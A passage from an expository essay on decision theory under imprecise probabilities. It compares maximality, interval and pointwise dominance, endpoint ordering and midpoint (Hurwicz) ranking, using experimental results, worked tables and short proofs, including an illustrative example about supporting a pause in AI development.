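A person who gives an interval may still be able to rank the options but like mixing them, just as investors like to spread their risks. Economists call preferences *convex* if, whenever two options are each at least as good as a third, any mixture of the two is also at least as good as the third. Halevy and colleagues therefore looked for answers that a liking for mixing cannot explain.

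Suppose a subject gives 0.55 as the upper end for both bets. If this subject can rank every pair of options, then

1. an equal mixture of the left bet and a 55% lottery is at least as good as the 55% lottery alone, since the subject chose that mixture;
2. the same holds for an equal mixture of the right bet and the 55% lottery;
3. by convexity, a coin toss between these two mixtures is also at least as good as the 55% lottery.

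But the coin toss gives a one-quarter chance of holding each bet and a one-half chance of holding the lottery. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 52.5%. This is less than 55%, so the subject cannot both have convex preferences and rank every pair.

In 59% of rounds, subjects gave a single probability for each bet. Most of these answers fitted ordinary expected value with one probability function. In 31% of all rounds the subject was certain which shape was larger, and in 21% they put both bets at exactly 0.5. In the other 41% of rounds, subjects gave at least one interval, and they mixed the two bets in 91% of those. In 43% of the rounds with intervals, the answers conflicted with every complete and convex preference that meets a mild transitivity condition. About 73% of subjects gave such answers at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds.

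Confusion does not seem to explain the results. Among the 90 subjects who got at least four of five quiz questions right on the first attempt, 63% still fell outside the class at least once. Subjects also spent slightly longer on the rounds in which they did so.

One pair of rounds in an experiment by Halevy and colleagues separates indifference from being unable to rank. Each subject saw two squares in one round and two rectangles with almost the same areas in another. The tasks were about equally hard, with subjects picking the larger shape 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, they put both bets at 0.5 in half of the rounds and gave an interval in 32%. For the rectangles, which require comparing two side lengths at once, these figures were 18% and 54%, so subjects more often lacked a definite probability when they had more features to weigh.

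Halevy and colleagues then compared the answers with Bewley's theory. Because the experiment had no status quo, they assumed that people mix when they cannot rank. Someone whose probability for the left shape runs from a to b should then give the interval from 1 − b to 1 − a for the right shape, so the four ends of the two intervals should average 0.5. In rounds with an interval, 51% of these averages fell between 0.49 and 0.51. Under a broad family of complete preferences, which includes most models that use several probability functions, the two upper ends should add up to no more than 1, but their sum averaged 1.26.

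An average of 0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. The intervals 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.55 both average 0.5, though Bewley's theory would require them to match, and subjects may simply like to place sliders symmetrically. Halevy and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test any particular theory of incomplete preferences. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) ran a separate experiment on choices between lotteries and found that fewer than 15% of observations fitted convex preferences, which is some evidence against the idea that people mix because they like mixtures. These experiments make it more credible that some comparisons leave people without a ranking, but they don't settle whether people ought to have one.

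### One function against all the others

Few people dispute that we should prefer an option that is better on every function in P. But contributors to the EA Forum event raised several objections to the stronger claim that this is the *only* ground for preferring one option to another.

Suppose A's expected value ranges from −0.001 to 1,000,000, and the alternative is a sure 0. Maximality leaves the two unranked, and would do so even if the upper end were a billion. If P has two extreme points, which give A the values −0.001 and 1,000,000, then A's expected value is negative only on mixtures that put more than 99.9999999% of the weight on the unfavourable one, but those mixtures are enough to block a preference for A. Similarly, if a group of people faces torture for life, and one action might add a nanosecond of torture or might prevent all of it, depending on the probability function, maximality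 permits doing nothing.

A defender can first question whether the unfavourable function belongs in P. If it rests on a far-fetched reading of the evidence, the person should leave it out, and A then dominates. DiGiovanni argues that ordinary choices work like this. No plausible function makes wandering blindly in the road safer than using the pavement, so maximality gives the sensible answer. Critics reply that unanimity may fail even here if we allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, or exotic ones such as living in a simulation. How often the rule fails to rank options in daily life depends on how strict we are about which functions to admit, which the rule does not specify.

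Defenders also point out that maximality permits either option rather than recommending the sure 0, and that people can have reasons to act that do not depend on total expected value. A duty to help people in front of us, for example, could settle the torture case. This reply works less well for an investor whose only aim is money and who therefore has no such reasons. If the investment has the same range of −0.001 to 1,000,000, it still seems strange to regard turning it down as just as acceptable as making it.

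### Small changes with large effects

Now suppose the investor learns something trivial that raises the lower end of A's range from −0.001 to 0.001 and leaves the upper end at 1,000,000. A now strictly dominates the sure 0, though the two were unranked before. A change of 0.002 at the lower end was enough to produce a full preference, while all the earlier evidence that A might be worth a million had no effect on the ranking.

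The same jump can occur as we consider more distant consequences. Suppose a project has a direct benefit of 10 and indirect effects between −h and h. If h is 9.9, the project is worth between 0.1 and 19.9 and dominates doing nothing. If looking a little further ahead raises h to 10.1, the project is worth between −0.1 and 20.1, and the preference for it disappears.

Any rule that gives definite preferences must change its ranking at some point. Ordinary expected value does so when an option's expected advantage over the alternative goes from −0.001 to 0.001, but the two options are almost equally good on both sides of that change, so the choice between them matters little. Under maximality, the ranking can change while one option is ahead by a million on some functions, which makes the change look arbitrary.

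Defenders of pointwise dominance can reply that betterness is itself vague, so there is no exact point at which A becomes determinately better. That removes the sharp jump from the theory, but a person who has to act must still draw a line somewhere. Defenders can also say that the earlier evidence did have an effect, because it raised A's value on many functions and reduced the improvement still needed for dominance. But it left at least one function on which A was not better, and on their view A must be better on every function.

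### Whether only the extremes count

Another objection starts from DiGiovanni's example of a pause in AI development. Suppose the probability that a pause would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Suppose also that backing the right side is worth 1 and the wrong side −1.

| Option | Expected value at 0.45 | Expected value at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause | −0.1 | 0.3 |
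| Oppose a pause | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are permissible. We would get the same result if P contained only the two functions that assign 0.45 and 0.65, so the functions in between seem to make no difference. A person with a single probability of exactly 0.5 would also find all three options permissible. The critic concludes that maximality discards what made the interval informative, which is that it leans towards a pause. The critic also compares the rule to motivated reasoning, because a person can defend any option by finding one function that favours it.

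Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding. Maximality requires agreement among all the functions in P, and checking the extreme points is just a shortcut for testing this. Looking for a function that disagrees is the usual way to test a claim about all of them.

A person with a probability of 0.5 is indifferent, so adding 0.01 to the value of supporting a pause would settle the choice. With the interval, supporting a pause would strictly dominate doing neither only if more than 0.1 were added to its value. Opposing a pause would need more than 0.3, because the interval leans toward supporting one.

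The critic is right that the lean has no effect on the choice as it stands. Maximality does not provide even a weak reason to support a pause when the probability is 0.45 to 0.65, although someone might think that such a range gives one.

### Where the set ends

DiGiovanni admits that the ends of such an interval are vague, and that 0.42 to 0.66 or 0.5 to 0.7 might describe the same beliefs equally well. But the choice of ends can decide the ranking. With the same payoffs, supporting a pause compares with doing neither as follows:

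| Set of probabilities | Range for supporting a pause | Compared with a sure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.66 | −0.16 to 0.32 | unranked |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.30 | unranked |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.40 | weakly dominates |
| 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.02 to 0.40 | strictly dominates |

This gives defenders of maximality a dilemma. If they choose exact ends, the ranking may depend on a choice they admit is arbitrary. If they leave the ends vague, it may be indeterminate whether the person has a preference at all.

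DiGiovanni replies that any formal model of vague beliefs involves some arbitrary choices, and that this does not justify adding more. Picking a single probability would be more arbitrary than picking an interval. This is a good answer to someone who wants a single probability function, but it is less effective against someone who accepts the set and proposes a different way to rank options, such as by midpoints. Moving one end of a range by 0.1 moves its midpoint by only 0.05, and doesn't take any option from unranked to fully preferred.

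A defender could instead accept the second half of the dilemma. If A dominates B under every acceptable way of drawing the boundary, A is clearly better. If it dominates under some but not others, there may be no fact about whether the person should prefer A. Mogensen also mentions the possibility of letting functions belong to P to different degrees, as in a fuzzy set. But "better on every function in the set" then no longer has a single meaning, because we have to say what degree of membership a function needs before its disagreement counts.

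### What it means to be in the set

The objections all assume that there is something to learn from P besides whether its members agree. They appeal to how many functions favour an option, by how much, or how far the dissenting function is from the rest. The main defence of maximality denies that any of this is evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We want to compare options by expected value, which requires a probability function.
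2. Our evidence rules out some functions but leaves several.
3. Each remaining function is just one admissible reading of the evidence. Being in P does not make it more typical, more reliable or better supported than any other member.
4. So if two members disagree about A and B, the evidence does not favour either option.

If this is right, pointwise dominance should not rank the options in the case of −0.001 and 1,000,000. P does not come with a way of measuring its parts, so we cannot say that A is better on a large majority of it, even if it feels that way. Suppose the probability of an event may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If we measure the set by probability, exactly half of it makes the event more likely than not. If we measure it by odds, p/(1 − p), it runs from 0.25 to 4, and the part above 1 makes up 3/3.75, or 80%, of its length. The set is the same in both cases, and nothing in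 it makes one of these measures the right one.

The idea of an outlier has a similar problem, because a function that gives one option its lowest expected value may give another a value in the middle of its range. In the soup-can example, p₁ gives B its lowest value but gives A neither its lowest nor its highest. So giving one option its lowest or highest value is no sign that a function is implausible.

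The defence covers only comparisons by expected value, so a person may still have other reasons to prefer A. But it implies that anyone who wants to draw further conclusions from P must add something to P and explain where the addition comes from.

Critics reply by questioning step 3. We can tell plausible probability functions from implausible ones, and it would be surprising if we could never judge one admissible function more plausible than another. The boundary of the set is also vague. If there is no exact point where functions stop being admissible, plausibility probably declines gradually, and functions near the edge have less support than those further in. A different ranking under a function near the edge should then carry less weight.

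Defenders answer that plausibility does not come in degrees and leaves some functions unranked. On their account, we should drop a function from P whenever another available function is more plausible, so P contains only functions that we cannot rank against one another. Vagueness then means that it can be unsettled whether one function is more plausible than another, which does not give us a scale for weighting them.

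Kollin and colleagues also consider it close to incoherent to reject exact probabilities as arbitrary and then demand exact weights for the functions. But degrees of plausibility need not be exact weights. A person might only be able to sort functions into a smaller set of very plausible ones and a larger set that adds the less plausible. Suppose the smaller set gives a probability of 0.52 to 0.60 that a pause would help, and the larger one gives 0.45 to 0.65. Supporting a pause is then worth between 0.04 and 0.20 on the smaller set, so it dominates doing neither on that set but not on the larger one. As with the similar confidence levels that Loui and colleagues used for the berry, it is still difficult to decide which level is enough to act on.

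The dispute therefore depends on why a person has a set of functions. The defence succeeds if P contains the functions that remain after every justified comparison between them, and agreement among them is then all that P can provide. If P instead comes from drawing a line across a gradual scale of plausibility, using maximality discards information that the person has. The second account seems closer to how people would actually arrive at an interval such as 0.45 to 0.65, since few would say that 0.46 was fully admissible and 0.44 not at all.

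Even so, degrees of plausibility would not support every objection. In the veto case, the figure of 1,000,000 measures how much A might be worth, not how plausible the functions are that give A a high value. If the function that gives A −0.001 were the most plausible one in P, grading the functions by plausibility would strengthen the case for letting it block the preference.

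## Ranking by the midpoint of the range

Interval dominance and pointwise dominance both leave many pairs of options unranked. A person who wants an answer for every pair can instead reduce each range to a single number and compare the numbers. Write low(A) and high(A) for the lowest and highest expected values of option A over P. Midpoint ranking uses their average,

M(A) = (low(A) + high(A)) / 2,

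and ranks A above B when M(A) > M(B). It belongs to a family of rules that differ in how much weight they give to each end.

### Weighting the two ends

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted average of its worst and best results. Applied to expected values, the *Hurwicz rule* gives option A the score

H(A) = α × low(A) + (1 − α) × high(A),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that stays the same for every option. A larger α means more caution. When α is 1, only the lowest expected value counts, and the rule becomes *maximin* (the Γ-maximin of the previous section). When α is 0, only the highest counts, which gives "maximax". Midpoint ranking is the case where α is 1/2.

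*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives an example in which an investor chooses among four stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The evidence gives the first scenario a probability of at least 0.4 and the third a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The last column adds the midpoints.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Midpoint |
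|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 | 26.25 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 | 35.8 |

Stock 2 comes first under maximin, maximax and midpoint ranking. The order of the other stocks depends on α. Stock 1 is second under maximin, third under midpoint ranking and last under maximax.

Jaffray, whose work Denœux reviews, suggests a way to find a person's α. The person considers receiving an amount, knowing only that it lies between 0 and 100, and names a lottery that pays either 0 or 100 and would be equally good. If that lottery has a 40% chance of paying 0, the person's α is 0.4. Midpoint ranking corresponds to an α of 0.5, so it treats a range like a fair coin toss between its two ends.

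Economists who extended Hurwicz's idea to sets of probability functions call the result "α-maxmin expected utility". They mostly use it to describe people, with α measuring a person's attitude to ambiguity. Some people may be more cautious than others without making a mistake. Nothing in the model makes 1/2 the correct value of α, so choosing it requires a separate argument.

### When both ends are higher

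Some comparisons come out the same for every α. *Endpoint ordering* ranks A at least as high as B when both ends of A's range are at least as high as the matching ends of B's. If both ends are strictly higher, A is above B under every Hurwicz rule, and the converse also holds:

1. If low(A) > low(B) and high(A) > high(B), then any weighted average of A's ends is higher than the same weighted average of B's.
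2. If A scores higher for every α, then it does so at α = 1, which means low(A) > low(B), and at α = 0, which means high(A) > high(B).

Denœux recommends endpoint ordering for someone who accepts the Hurwicz rule but has no idea which α to use. It ranks stock 2 above the other three stocks. Interval dominance doesn't rank any of the four above another. Maximality removes stocks 3 and 4 but keeps stock 1, because if the first scenario has probability 0.6 and the third 0.4, stock 1 is worth 31.4 and stock 2 only 30.2. Endpoint ordering doesn't take this probability function into account because it uses only the ends of the ranges, which show neither the 31.4 nor the shortfall of 1.2.

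Destercke (2010), in *A Decision Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed a choice rule that compares the ends of the options' ranges pair by pair, and argued that it is easy to compute and can speed up more demanding rules. Finding all the ends for n options takes 2n linear programs, one more than interval dominance needs. Testing for pointwise dominance only in pairs where both ends are in the right order can save time, since an option that is better on every function cannot have either end below the matching end of its rival's range.

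In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2025) set out axioms for the strict version of endpoint ordering. They illustrate it with scouts who compare young basketball players by "floor" and "ceiling". One player ranks above another if both the floor and the ceiling are higher. A scout who used interval dominance would rank one player above another only if the first player's floor were above the second's ceiling, which might happen only for a once-in-a-generation talent.

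Several of their axioms, on transitivity, continuity under small changes in mixtures, and mixing with a sure outcome, also appear in the defence of interval dominance by Echenique and colleagues. But Bardier's group also require an option with a better outcome in every state to rank higher, which interval dominance violates. Two further axioms concern sure amounts:

- If every sure amount that is unranked against A is also unranked against B, then A and B are unranked.
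- Suppose one sure amount is unranked against A but ranks above B, and another is unranked against B but ranks below A. Then A ranks above B.

Suppose A ranges from 3 to 8 and B from 1 to 6. A sure 7 is in A's range but above all of B's, while a sure 2 is in B's range but below all of A's. Both comparisons favour A, so the second of these axioms ranks A above B. If A instead ranged from 4 to 5, any sure amount in its range would also be in B's, so the first axiom would leave the pair unranked.

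These axioms allow one set of functions for the worst case and another for the best case. Two more axioms make the sets the same. They concern pairs of options that hedge each other perfectly, so an equal mixture of the two amounts to a sure outcome. For such a pair, one option must rank above the mixture exactly when the mixture ranks above the other.

In the same paper, Bardier and colleagues consider rankings that compare every pair of options and keep all the strict rankings given by endpoint ordering. They prove that such a ranking must be a Hurwicz rule with a fixed α if it also meets the conditions on continuity, mixing with sure outcomes, and better outcomes in every state. Someone who accepts endpoint ordering and these conditions therefore has only α left to choose, and α = 1/2 gives the midpoint rule.

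Some indirect evidence suggests that people compare options in this way. Under the "Immediate Acceptance" system for assigning students to schools, people often misreport their preferences. Bardier and colleagues cite Troyan and Morrill's explanation that a false report is tempting if it has a better best case or a better worst case than a truthful one. This fits the idea that people pay attention to both ends of the range, but it doesn't show how they weigh them against each other.

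### Ignoring what lies between the ends

The midpoint uses only the worst and best payoffs, which stay the same however finely we divide the scenarios. An average over all the scenarios can change, as Denœux shows with the same four stocks and an investor who knows nothing about the scenarios. If each scenario gets equal weight, stock 4 is worth 41 and stock 2 is worth 40.3. If we then split the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, no payoff changes, but with equal weights on the four resulting states, stock 2 is worth 42.5 and stock 4 only 36.25. The investor would switch from stock 4 to stock 2 because of an irrelevant question.

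Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz turned this observation into a theorem about choice under complete ignorance. They assumed that relabelling the options and states makes no difference, and that merging two states makes no difference if each option has the same payoff in both. They also assumed that if we shrink a menu without removing all of its best options, the best ones that remain are still best, and that an option never ranks below another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Under some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that only the worst and best payoff of each option can affect the ranking.

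The theorem has the uncomfortable consequence that an option that pays 100 in one state and 0 in ninety-nine others ranks equally with one that pays 0 in one state and 100 in ninety-nine others. This is defensible if the division into a hundred states is arbitrary, but less so if the person has any reason to think the states are roughly equally likely. Such a person is not completely ignorant, so P should exclude the functions that put nearly all the probability on one state.

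Using only an option's lowest and highest expected values also avoids the previous section's problem that P has no natural way of measuring the size of its parts. These two values are the same whether we describe P by probabilities or by odds. We find their midpoint on the scale of value, where equal distances already have a meaning.

### Why the middle

The most common argument for setting α at 1/2 is symmetry. Any other weight favours hope or caution, and a person with no reason to favour either should not do so. But the evidence may not support both ends of the range equally. If the functions near the upper end are only just admissible and those near the lower end are well supported, the midpoint gives the upper end too much influence. A cautious person may also reply that caution is a reasonable attitude and needs no special evidence.

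Another argument is that the midpoint keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. If an option's range is 2 to 6, an estimate of 4 is wrong by at most 2, whichever function turns out to be right. An estimate of 5 could be wrong by 3. This is a good reason to report the midpoint when someone asks for a single estimate of one option's value. Choosing between two options is a different problem, because the error that matters is then in the difference between them. Suppose P has three extreme points:

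| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A minus B | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A has the higher midpoint, but choosing A may mean losing 3 relative to B, while choosing B means losing at most 1 relative to A. If the aim is to limit the loss from a mistaken choice, B is the better option.

We could instead rank A above B when the midpoint of their *difference* is above 0, but this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose that on three extreme points A has values 1, 1, −2, B has −1, 2, −1, and C has 0, 0, 0. A minus B is 2, −1, −1, which has midpoint 0.5, so A ranks above B. B minus C is −1, 2, −1, so B ranks above C by the same margin. C minus A is −1, −1, 2, so C ranks above A. Ranking by each option's own midpoint cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each option one number that does not depend on the alternatives.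 Every Hurwicz rule is transitive for the same reason, and so is expected value under a single function.

Ranking by midpoints also works well when we are unsure where P ends. In the previous section, four similar intervals for the probability that a pause in AI development would help gave three different results under pointwise dominance. The midpoints for supporting a pause on those intervals are 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.21. All are above 0, so supporting a pause ranks above doing neither each time. In general, the midpoint of a range moves no further than whichever end moves more.

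Small changes in the ends of the range move the midpoint only slightly, but when the stakes are high, a small change in P can move the ends far. Suppose a project costs 1 and yields a billion with a probability between 0 and 0.001. Its expected value ranges from −1 to 999,999, with a midpoint just under 500,000. If we lower the upper probability to 0.0005, the midpoint falls by 250,000. Midpoint ranking would still favour the project over doing nothing, but its rank among other large projects could depend on a difference in probability that nobody can judge. This is a form of the objection that only the extremes count, which critics also raise against maximality.

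### Two bets and a sure gain

Midpoint ranking does better than maximality on Elga's pair of bets from the previous section. Bet A is against the event and Bet B is on it, and each wins 15 or loses 10. The person knows in advance that both bets will be offered, one after the other, with no new evidence in between. The probability p of the event lies between 0.1 and 0.8.

| | Expected value | Range | Midpoint |
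|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 | 3.75 |
| Bet B | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 | 1.25 |
| Both | 5 | 5 to 5 | 5 |

Refusing a bet is worth 0. Under midpoint ranking, the person accepts both bets and gains the sure 5 that maximality allows them to miss. Maximin does even worse if the person considers each bet separately, because each bet's lowest value is below 0, so they must refuse both.

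The two midpoints add up to 5 because the two bets always pay a total of 5. In general, if bets A and B always pay a total of k, then B is worth k minus the value of A on every function. B's range runs from k − high(A) to k − low(A), so its midpoint is k − M(A). The two midpoints therefore add up to k, and at least one of them must have the same sign as k, so the person cannot refuse both bets when k is positive or accept both when k is negative.

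No other α gives both of these guarantees. At α = 0.8, Bet A scores −1.5 and Bet B scores −4, so the person refuses both and misses a sure gain of 5. A hopeful person, with α = 0.2, can accept a sure loss when offered the other side of each bet. One then wins 10 if the event occurs and loses 15 otherwise, while the other loses 15 if it occurs and wins 10 otherwise. These bets score 1.5 and 4, so the person accepts both, although together they lose 5 for certain. Avoiding both problems is a stronger reason to choose 1/2 than symmetry alone.

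Elga considers whether a defender of permissive rules such as maximality could forbid refusing both bets without ranking options by their midpoints. One proposal is that acting narrows a person's beliefs. Someone who refuses Bet A drops the probability functions on which it was worth taking. This leaves probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bet B is worth taking at all of them. But the same proposal implies that someone unsure about the weather becomes confident of rain by putting on a raincoat. They have learned nothing about the weather, so their opinion should not change.

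Another proposal is that a person who refuses Bet A forms a plan to accept Bet B and then follows it. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Sally may refuse Bet B if it is offered alone. Bet B has the same consequences for her if she has already refused Bet A, so it is hard to see why she must then accept it. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether a plan can itself be a reason to act. People often treat plans as reasons, as the previous section noted, but a defender of maximality who relies on this needs a theory of plans as well as a theory of imprecise beliefs.

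### One event, and then several

Midpoint ranking passes Elga's test because, for bets on one event, it is the same as ordinary expected value. Suppose an option pays a if the event occurs and b if it does not. Its expected value is b + (a − b)p, which is a straight line in p. If p ranges from p₁ to p₂, the ends of the option's range come from p₁ and p₂, and their average is

b + (a − b)(p₁ + p₂)/2.

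The midpoint of a bet's range is its expected value at the middle probability. In the example, the middle of 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.45, so Bet A is worth 15 − 11.25 = 3.75 and Bet B is worth 11.25 − 10 = 1.25. By contrast, a person with α = 0.7 values Bet A as if p were 0.59 and Bet B as if p were 0.31, so no single probability fits both valuations.

The result extends to any number of states if P is symmetric about some function q, meaning that each member of P has a matching member at the same distance on the opposite side of q. Each option's range is then centred on its expected value under q, but many sets are not symmetric about any function.

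The soup can from the first section is an example. Three tickets each pay 1 if a particular outcome occurs, so each ticket's expected value is the probability of its outcome.

| Ticket | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Top up | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Side | 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Upside down | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.325 |

The midpoints add up to 1.075. Exactly one of the three outcomes must occur, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and no single probability function can assign all three midpoints.

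This exposes the person to sure losses. Suppose a seller offers the tickets one at a time for 0.32, 0.42 and 0.32. Each purchase has a midpoint of 0.005, so the person buys all three, paying 1.06 for tickets that together return 1. If the person could instead sell the tickets at the same prices, selling all three would bring in 1.06 and cost 1, a sure gain of 0.06. But each sale has a midpoint of −0.005, so the person refuses all of them.

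Elga criticises permissive rules because they allow a person to refuse a sure gain piece by piece. Elga thinks midpoint rules avoid this fault because they make people bet as if they had precise probabilities, but with three outcomes they need not have that effect. Midpoint ranking then requires a person to refuse the sales, whereas maximality only permits it. The person could avoid the loss by evaluating all three trades as a package, but a defender of maximality can give the same advice about Bets A and B. Midpoint ranking therefore has a clear advantage in this kind of test only when P has a centre. The problem arises because the midpoint of a sum need not be the sum of the midpoints, which is also why adding the same prospect to two options can reverse their order.

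### Whether midpoints bring precision back

Elga objects that ranking by midpoints defeats the purpose of using a set. In the example of the stranger with the bag, suppose the probability that the next object is toothpaste lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and a ticket pays $100 if the object is toothpaste and nothing otherwise. Under midpoint ranking, the ticket is worth exactly $45, so the person should pay any price below that and refuse any price above it. But a set was used because the evidence did not support an exact probability, and it is strange that the same evidence should support an exact price.

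Lennertz (2022) raises a similar question about a more general rule, which requires a person to always act on one particular function in their representor. It is unclear in what sense that function is not simply the person's precise beliefs.

One reply is that beliefs and choices serve different purposes. Denœux describes a model by Philippe Smets in which a person reasons with imprecise beliefs and converts them into a single probability function only when a decision is due. A set can then record how much evidence the person has, even if the price of a ticket does not. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives up one of the original reasons for using sets, which was to justify preferring a bet on a coin known to be fair over a bet on a coin the person knows nothing about. Midpoint ranking values the two bets equally, since both ranges are centred on 0.5.

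The set still affects how the person responds to evidence. Suppose p lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and a test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the event will occur and a 20% chance if it won't. If the test comes back positive, updating each function by Bayes' rule gives a new range of about 0.31 to 0.94, with a midpoint of 0.62. A person who started with a single probability of 0.45, the midpoint of the original range, would now be at 0.77, so using midpoints is not equivalent to having a precise probability of 0.45.

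However, this difference can lose a person money. Suppose a ticket sold before the test pays 1 if the event occurs, with a full refund if the test is negative. Someone who ranks by midpoints would buy it for anything up to about 0.77 and, after a positive result, sell it for anything above 0.62. They could therefore buy it for 0.75 and, if the test is positive, sell it for 0.65, losing 0.10. If the test is negative, they get their money back and gain nothing.

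Another reply is that the midpoint need not be exact, because the ends of the range are vague. If the lower probability is between 0.08 and 0.12 and the upper one is between 0.78 and 0.82, the midpoint is between 0.43 and 0.47. The ticket is then worth between $43 and $47, and no precise price follows from the evidence.

But if the person may refuse any trade within that band, the two-bet problem arises again on a smaller scale. They could decline to buy the ticket at $44 and also decline to sell it at $46, although doing both would earn a sure $2. Under maximality with exact ends of 0.1 and 0.8, they could decline to buy at $11 and to sell at $79, and so miss a sure $68. Vague midpoints greatly reduce the sure gain a person can miss, but they don't eliminate it. Someone who thinks a rational person would never pass up even a sure $2 will have to accept an exact price.

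## When the rules agree and when they part

Interval dominance, pointwise dominance and midpoint ranking never rank two options in opposite directions. If A interval-dominates B, then A also pointwise dominates B. If A pointwise dominates B, both ends of A's range are at least as high as the matching ends of B's (endpoint ordering), so A's midpoint is at least as high too. The rules therefore differ mainly in how many pairs they rank.

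### The chain of implications

Each step has a short proof. Let p be any function in P.

1. *From interval to pointwise dominance.* A's value on p is at least its lowest value, and B's value on p is at most its highest. If low(A) > high(B), then E_p(A) ≥ low(A) > high(B) ≥ E_p(B), so A is better on p. This holds for every p.
2. *From pointwise dominance to endpoint ordering.* If A is at least as good as B on every function, then E_p(A) ≥ E_p(B) ≥ low(B) for every p. None of A's values is below low(B), so low(A) ≥ low(B). In the same way, E_p(B) ≤ E_p(A) ≤ high(A) for every p, so high(B) ≤ high(A).
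3. *From endpoint ordering to midpoints.* Adding low(A) ≥ low(B) to high(A) ≥ high(B) and halving both sides gives M(A) ≥ M(B).

None of these steps works in reverse. In the table below, P has two functions, and each entry gives an option's values on them.

| A | B | A ranks above B under | but not under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | pointwise dominance | interval dominance |
| 3, 1 | 0, 2 | endpoint ordering | pointwise dominance |
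| 0, 10 | 3, 5 | midpoint ranking | endpoint ordering |

The top two rows have the same ranges, 1 to 3 for A and 0 to 2 for B. In the top row A leads by 1 under both functions, while in the middle row it leads by 3 under one and trails by 1 under the other. A rule that uses only the ends of the ranges must rank A and B the same way in both rows.

In the bottom row, B's range lies strictly inside A's, so neither option can dominate the other. A is better than B under the function that gives A its highest value and worse under the one that gives A its lowest. Midpoint ranking still puts A first, because A's midpoint is 5 and B's is 4. Comparisons between a risky project and a safer one often follow this pattern, and midpoint ranking always ranks one option above the other unless their midpoints are equal.

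### Dominance with equal midpoints

The chain promises only that the midpoint of a dominating option is *at least* as high. If P is closed, there are finitely many states and the dominance is strict, the midpoint is strictly higher. Some function p then gives A its lowest value, so

low(A) = E_p(A) > E_p(B) ≥ low(B).

Some function q gives B its highest value, so

high(B) = E_q(B) < E_q(A) ≤ high(A).

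Both ends of A's range are strictly higher, and so is the midpoint.

If A dominates B and their midpoints are equal, their ranges must also have the same ends, since neither end of A's range can be lower than B's. This can happen when dominance is weak. Suppose P has three extreme points, on which A is worth 0, 1 and 2 and B is worth 0, 0.5 and 2. A is never worse and sometimes better, but both options range from 0 to 2 and have a midpoint of 1.

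Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, gives a more natural example with a coin of unknown bias. Bet *a* pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and bet *b* pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the chance of heads is c, then *a* is worth c pounds and *b* is worth c¹⁰ pounds. With a fair coin, *a* is worth 50p and *b* about a tenth of a penny. Both bets are worth nothing when c is 0 and £1 when c is 1, so their values have the same range, and every Hurwicz rule, including midpoint ranking, ranks them equally. Bradley regards this as a serious fault, because *a* is worth more than *b* under nearly every probability function and less under none.

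The result gets worse if *b* pays an extra penny whatever happens. Its range is then 0.01 to 1.01, so endpoint ordering and midpoint ranking both put it above *a*. Yet *a* is worth more for every chance of heads from 0.02 to 0.99, and about 69p more at 0.77. Pointwise dominance avoids this mistake but leaves the pair unranked, because *b* is worth a penny more when the chance of heads is exactly 0 or 1. Bradley would like a rule that excludes such an "almost dominated" bet, and concedes that pointwise dominance does not.

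The other way to get dominance with equal midpoints is for P not to be closed. Suppose there are three states, and all a person knows is that the second has some chance of occurring, so P contains every probability function that gives it a probability above 0. Let A be worth 0, 1 and 2 in the three states, and B 0, 0.5 and 2. A's expected value exceeds B's by half the probability of the second state, which is always positive, so A strictly dominates B. But the expected values of both options range over all the numbers strictly between 0 and 2, so both midpoints are 1.

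Ties of this kind need at least three states. With two states, each option's value is a straight line in the probability p. If two lines have the same range and one is never below the other, they are the same line.

### When two rules coincide

If P contains a single function, every range shrinks to a point, and all three rules simply compare two expected values.

With more functions, interval and pointwise dominance can still coincide. Under Denœux's definitions, they differ only in that interval dominance also compares A's value on one function with B's value on another. These extra comparisons make no difference if a single function gives both A's lowest value and B's highest. A's lead on that function is low(A) − high(B), so if A leads on every function, its whole range is above B's.

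This happens when the options depend on different events whose probabilities can vary separately, as in the section on interval dominance. It also happens when two bets take opposite sides of one event. Suppose the event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. A pays a fixed bonus whether or not the event occurs, plus 10 if it does, and B pays 10 if it does not. A probability of 0.2 is worst for A and best for B, making A worth 2 before the bonus and B worth 8. A therefore needs a bonus of more than 6 to dominate B under either rule.

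Interval dominance and pointwise dominance also agree when one option is a constant, because a constant has the same value on every function. The objections to pointwise dominance that rest on comparing an investment with a sure 0 therefore also apply to interval dominance.

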